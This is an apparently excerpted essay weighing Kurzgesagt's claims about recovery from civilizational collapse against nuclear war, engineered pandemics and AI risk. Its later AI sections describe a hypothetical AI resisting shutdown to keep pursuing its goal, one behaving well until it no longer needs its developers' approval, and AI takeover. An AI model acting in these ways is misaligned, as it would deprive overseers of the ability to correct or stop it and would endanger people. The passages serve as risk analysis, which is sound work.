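Kurzgesagt says modern crops would save survivors from having to start farming from scratch. Maize is ten times bigger than its wild ancestor, and ancient tomatoes were the size of peas. This would help, but many modern varieties are hybrids whose seeds do not breed true, and high yields depend on fertilizer. In a draft on rebuilding industry, Rodriguez suggests using older varieties from seed vaults, potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. Survivors could do all of this without a factory if they knew how.

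Kurzgesagt says much of this knowledge would survive in the world's 2.6 million libraries. According to MacAskill's notes, at least 230,000 are in countries without a defence pact with a nuclear power, so many should escape even an all-out war. Books are less useful for skills that people learn on the job, and Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. Buildings would also deteriorate, since modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after about twenty years.

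Kurzgesagt acknowledges that many high-tech industries need huge demand and parts from several continents, so technology would go a long way backwards even if every factory survived. But it notes that industry first arose 12,000 years after farming, and says that doing it again "shouldn't be that hard", at least on evolutionary timescales. This is the weakest step in the argument, because farming began independently in several places but industrialization happened only once, and one case can't show whether it was likely or a fluke. MacAskill concedes that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industry, and that nobody knows whether they would ever have industrialized. He still thinks survivors would find it easier, because they would know that industry was possible and roughly how it worked.

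Rodriguez estimated that surviving knowledge and materials would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than development was the first time. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. Assuming a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, she concluded that humanity had a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering. But her method assumes that people would eventually re-industrialize unless they went extinct from natural causes first, and whether they would re-industrialize is the question in doubt.

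Rodriguez posted the draft in 2022, two years after she stopped work on it. She warned that parts were probably wrong and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. He finds it hard to see how climate change could lead directly to collapse, since temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land would thaw (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022). His argument concerns rich countries with time and money to adapt. He adds in his notes that even 15 degrees of warming would not push North America, Europe or China past the lethal limits of the main crops, but staying within those limits does not show that people could farm well there with hand tools.

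### Coal as insurance

Easily mined coal powered the Industrial Revolution. Kurzgesagt warns that survivors of a collapse might struggle to industrialize again if people use it all up now, and wants it left in the ground as "civilization insurance". Grace Clover (2022), in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, expects many readers to find this reason for giving up coal absurd, or at least too abstract.

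The argument depends on how much coal survivors could reach with simple tools, but the usual reserve figures count coal that companies can mine profitably with modern machinery. A commenter on John Halstead's *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022) guesses that the world burns about 1% of these reserves a year, so they would last about a century at the present rate. A far smaller population would need much less coal. North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine, produces 66 million tons a year, or 0.8 tons for each of 80 million survivors. They could not dig that fast by hand, and most would live far from Wyoming, but a few open pits could supply a small industry for a long time.

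Dartnell thinks people could recover without much coal or oil. Ironmakers used charcoal before coal, and rivers can drive mills and generators. If 80 million people survived, each would have a hundred times as much forest as a person has now, unless fire and cold had destroyed it. Survivors could also melt down scrap steel, which takes less fuel than making iron from ore. The first steps would probably be slower without coal, but recovery still looks possible.

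MacAskill once proposed buying a coal mine to keep it shut. Halstead put the full cost at over $500 million for one of the thirty largest American mines and found that the law often forbids it, since companies that lease federal coal must mine it or lose the lease. The commenter also estimated what leaving coal in the ground is worth as insurance, putting the risk of collapse at 2% and the chance that industry would then never return at 5%, for a combined risk of 0.1%. Doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove a twentieth of that risk. Keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal would cost about $500 billion, and government spending on clean energy research would buy roughly twenty times as much safety per dollar. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to make the insurance worth buying for its own sake. It is a better reason to leave surface coal rather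 than deep coal, since both do the same harm to the climate per ton but only surface coal would be much use to survivors.

### What kind of civilization would return

Viewers also objected that Kurzgesagt ignores politics. It treats recovery as a matter of food, fuel and know-how, and says nothing about who would own the land or command the surviving weapons. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, commented under A Happier World's script that permanent collapse is unlikely, though he would not rule it out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes more recent research in which a civilization's form of government also helps determine whether it lasts.

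*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* separates the chance that industry returns from the chance that a recovered civilization goes on to flourish. Researchers have studied the first at some length but have hardly looked at the second. Suppose, for illustration, that today's civilization has an 80% chance of a flourishing future and a rebuilt one would have 60%. If recovery is 97% likely, a collapse lowers the overall chance from 80% to about 58%, almost entirely because of the worse prospects after recovery. Kurzgesagt could therefore be right about recovery and still understate the damage.

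A rebuilt civilization might do better if the memory of the disaster made people more careful, but it might also start with less easily accessible fuel and worse institutions. Natural disasters would add little danger during the rebuilding. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the risk that they would cause extinction over a thousand years is about 0.1%. The greater danger would come once people had recovered modern technology and could again build nuclear weapons and engineer viruses.

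## AI beside nuclear war and engineered pandemics

In the collapse video, Kurzgesagt puts nuclear war, engineered viruses and climate change at roughly the same level. Since then it has made three videos about nuclear weapons, one about biotechnology, one about superintelligent AI and others about AI-generated content. People who try to estimate each cause's extinction risk usually put AI first and nuclear war well behind it.

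### Nuclear winter

Kurzgesagt's "What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?" (February 2024) explains how a nuclear war could starve people thousands of kilometres from the nearest explosion. Hot air from burning cities carries soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight there for up to about a decade, so the ground cools, rainfall drops and crops fail.

The death tolls come from a study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, it came out on 15 August 2022, the day before the collapse video. The table uses figures from Kurzgesagt's *Sources and further reading* for the nuclear winter video.

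| War | Weapons | Killed by the explosions | Starved within about two years | Fall in food calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small bombs | 100 | 27 million | up to 250 million | 7% |
| India and Pakistan, larger bombs | 250 | almost 130 million | 2 billion | almost 50% |
| NATO and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5 billion | about 90% |

Even after the largest war, more than a billion people would be alive at the end of the second year, over ten times as many as in the 99% case. More would probably starve later, because harvests would be worst in the third and fourth years. Australia, New Zealand and Argentina might be able to feed themselves.

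These numbers depend on assumptions about what people would do. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food and, in the version Kurzgesagt used, that people would eat half of the crops now fed to livestock. The team did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops, which would reduce deaths, or for shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would increase them.

The greatest scientific uncertainty is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Some estimates assume 11,000 kilograms of flammable material for every person living in the burned area. Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires after a small war between India and Pakistan and concluded that a nuclear winter was unlikely. Kurzgesagt lists their work as further reading but describes the differences between studies as mostly small. It relies on studies by two of the three experts it thanks, Xia and Brian Toon.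 The video does tell viewers that the research is unsettled and that everything depends on how much would burn.

### Engineered pandemics

Kurzgesagt's *The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear* (July 2023) attributes the danger of engineered pandemics to falling costs and open publication. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million when the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, and costs about $1,000 now. Discoveries that once needed a leading laboratory reach school classrooms in little more than a decade. Kurzgesagt concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before a well-meaning scientist publishes the design of a virus that could kill millions and somebody uses it. The fall in costs is well documented, but the conclusion is a judgement about what people will do.

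The title also sounds more dramatic than the claim behind it. Kurzgesagt's worst case for a single virus is hundreds of millions of deaths, which it calls worse than any nuclear bomb. Its notes compare the virus with one warhead, which would kill about 242,000 people on average in an exchange between the United States and Russia. Kurzgesagt's own figures put the deaths from a full nuclear war in the billions. Engineered viruses look worse than nuclear weapons mainly because far more people might one day be able to make them.

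Kurzgesagt proposes three steps:

- **Delay:** treat the genetic data of dangerous viruses as hazardous information, restrict who can order dangerous DNA and track the orders.
- **Detect:** monitor cities for microorganisms that suddenly become common.
- **Destroy:** clean indoor air with filters and ultraviolet lamps, and develop vaccines faster.

The plan comes from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who also checked the script. He calls the third step "defend". According to Jeremy's summary of *Delay, Detect, Defend*, this step includes keeping food, water, power and law enforcement going during an outbreak. Kurzgesagt leaves this out, though it matters a great deal for whether a pandemic turns into a collapse.

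Kurzgesagt is too hopeful in saying that governments could control dangerous biology much as they have controlled nuclear technology. Building a bomb requires rare material that inspectors can count, but anyone can copy a file of genetic data. Nuclear controls are also imperfect, since nine countries have nuclear weapons despite them. The comparison works better for companies that sell DNA, because regulators can require them to check their customers.

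AI could raise the risk of engineered pandemics by giving more people expert help. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders.

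For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave some of 153 novices access to AI models in a real laboratory. They found no significant difference between those with and without access in how many completed a core set of tasks. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent biologists, but weaker evidence about people with training or the much stronger models of late 2026.

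### AI's late arrival

"The Last Human" mentions asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and fast-spreading diseases, but not AI. In a July 2022 comment on Lizka's forum post, William Kiely called AI "the elephant in the room". He guessed that Kurzgesagt had feared mentioning AI would raise questions that spoiled viewers' optimism.

Seven weeks later, the collapse video mentioned AI only at the end, when it promoted MacAskill's book and described AI as a risk at least as grave as climate change. One effective altruist complained about this the day the video came out. Other viewers doubted that AI was an existential risk, because they thought AGI was very hard to build and a long way off. Their doubts make Kiely's guess more plausible. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and a video meant to inspire people could easily have put them off by bringing up hostile machines.

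Kurzgesagt devoted a whole video to AI in *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024). Brilliant, which sells online courses, sponsored it. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, had supported the videos on biotechnology and nuclear winter.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Kurzgesagt starts with evolution. Most animals have a narrow intelligence suited to a few tasks, because large brains use too much energy. Humans developed a general intelligence that they could apply to almost anything, and it gave them control of the planet. Kurzgesagt compares the limited intelligence of early AI programs to a flatworm's, and says the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 was more like a bee. Machine learning then let programs improve through training. Kurzgesagt considers ChatGPT a major step up but still narrow, and says it doesn't understand what it writes.

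The next step is AGI, which could do all kinds of mental work and which people could copy like other software. Kurzgesagt imagines a million copies working around the clock and thinking ten times faster than people. They would do as much thinking as 42 million scientists working 40-hour weeks, and the world has 8 million scientists. But clinical trials and telescope observations would not run ten times faster, so science would speed up by less than the increase in thinking.

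An AGI could also do AI research. Better AI would then produce still better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Whether progress would explode depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If AI doubled in ability in a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, it would reach some physical limit within two years. If each doubling took one and a half times as long as the last, because the remaining problems were harder, progress would slow even with AI doing all the work. Kurzgesagt says the process might take months, years or decades, and calls all of this speculative.

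The loop eventually produces a superintelligence that might find humans as stupid as humans find squirrels. It could bring enormous wealth and happiness, or it could end humanity.

### What the AI video leaves out

Kurzgesagt never explains why a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. It says only that nobody knows what its goals would be, and that humans have treated less intelligent animals badly. The analogy is weak because people eat animals and take their land to meet needs that a machine would not have.

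In the usual argument, an AI could endanger people without any ill will. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist being switched off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and it would seek ever more metal and energy, including what people need to live. Almost any other goal would give it similar reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The danger is therefore that training might produce an AI whose goals differ even slightly from what its developers intended.

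The AI video also gives no probability of disaster and no remedy. Viewers of the biotechnology video could look up careers in preventing pandemics, and the notes on nuclear winter list organisations they could support. Viewers of the AI video heard that they still had "plenty of time" to prepare by taking Brilliant's courses. Researchers were already working on ways to train AI to have the right goals, to test it for dangerous abilities and to limit the damage if training failed. Spending even a minute on this work would have made the video's ending less helpless.

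Kurzgesagt promised more videos on some of these possible futures, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Streamline lists nine episodes from the channel for January to mid-June 2026, on subjects such as trees, weight-loss drugs, memory and Germany's falling birth rate. The channel's videos about AI since 2024 cover what the technology is doing to the internet and to artists.

### The hammer and the researcher

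Kurzgesagt's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (October 2025) presents AI as a threat to reliable information. Kurzgesagt describes using AI to research brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine like stars. The studio could trace more than 80% of the resulting facts to real sources, but the AI had invented or exaggerated others. Another channel then published a popular video containing the same false facts, and future AI models might treat that video as a source. The studio says it merged several projects into one "fake project" for this story, so the story illustrates how errors can spread but not how often they do.

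Kurzgesagt had a commercial interest in the subject, because cheap AI videos compete with its own, and it ended by asking viewers to support human work by buying its calendar. Still, the threat was real, and in July 2026 YouTube's automatic detection mistook the studio's videos for AI slop and suppressed them (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*). Kurzgesagt has also faced AI imitations of its style. *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (Kottke, 2026) quotes its response that artists improve by struggling through a period when their work is not yet good.

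In the slop video, Kurzgesagt calls current AI "a very complex hammer" that does not understand what it is doing, but adds that AI is changing quickly. That caveat has held up better than the comparison. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) measured how long a task can take a skilled person before AI fails at it more than half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, this limit rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. People can still debate whether such a system understands anything, but they can no longer reasonably call it narrow.

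AI has also started doing the work that would drive an intelligence explosion. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October without help, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. People still chose the tasks and did much of the work, so the loop Kurzgesagt described in 2024 is only partly in place.

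Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will outperform human professionals. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened by 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

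### The risks compared

Toby Ord's 2020 book breaks down his one-in-six estimate by cause. The table compares his figures with those from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in each danger about extinction by 2100. Ord's estimates run to about 2120 and also include permanent collapse and dystopia. The last column leaves out Kurzgesagt's videos about AI-generated content because they don't deal with extinction.

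| Danger | Ord | Specialists | Superforecasters | Kurzgesagt videos since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 3 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 1 |

AI ranks first in all three columns of estimates, although Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters'. Ord put climate change, which gets much attention in the collapse video, at 0.1%. If Kurzgesagt had chosen its subjects by extinction risk, it would have made more videos about AI and fewer about nuclear weapons.

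It had good reasons not to. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice their figure for AI. Nuclear weapons also exist, and scientists can calculate much of what they would do. The estimates for AI are judgements about machines that nobody has built, by people who have often misjudged the technology. In 2025 the institute checked its participants' short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year, and it did. This does not prove that they also underestimated the danger, but it makes their low figure less reassuring.

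AI researchers are more worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

### Whether people could recover from AI

Kurzgesagt's argument that civilization could recover depends on there being survivors, knowledge they can use and a danger that ends. Nuclear war would probably meet all three conditions, since the soot clears within a decade or so. A pandemic would leave machines and libraries undamaged, and an outbreak stops when it runs out of people to infect. But some of the knowledge that helped survivors rebuild could also help someone release another virus.

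After a catastrophe involving AI, the survivors' chances of rebuilding depend largely on whether the AI keeps working. If it helped start a war and then stopped working because nobody was left to run the power stations, the survivors would be in much the same position as after any other war. But an AI that could maintain its own power supply and factories would remain, and it could stop the survivors from rebuilding whenever their plans conflicted with its own, even if they had farms, coal and 2.6 million libraries.

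Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, warns in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) that people could survive rather like zoo animals while AI reshaped the world without them. This would count as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if nobody died. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect something worse in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would leave no survivors to learn from it.

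Many people doubt that AI could take control. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) includes a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who disputes that intelligence is power. He points out that Einstein would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. This is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence alone is enough, but people do get cats to the vet by using tools and helpers, which a million cooperating copies of an AI would also have.

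Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect companies to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. A system that took an order about paperclips literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. METR's results measure what AI can do in tests, not how much power people will give it, so they do not refute this argument. The argument is weaker against an AI that understands what its developers want and behaves well until it no longer needs their approval.

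MacAskill had already treated AI differently from other dangers in *What We Owe the Future*. He noted that civilization could continue after an AI takeover, with machines running it, and he worried mainly that one set of values might become permanent. AI has since become much more central to his work. He and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They want governments to prepare not only for AI with the wrong goals, but also for new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and the question of whether digital minds have rights.

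In another 2025 essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that longtermists should pay more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of what it could. Removing the risk of extinction would gain 2% of the best possible future (a tenth of 20%), while making the most of survival would gain 72% (nine-tenths of 80%), or 36 times as much. The numbers are only an illustration, but the argument shows how far MacAskill, who sponsored the collapse video, has moved from the video's main question of whether survivors could rebuild.
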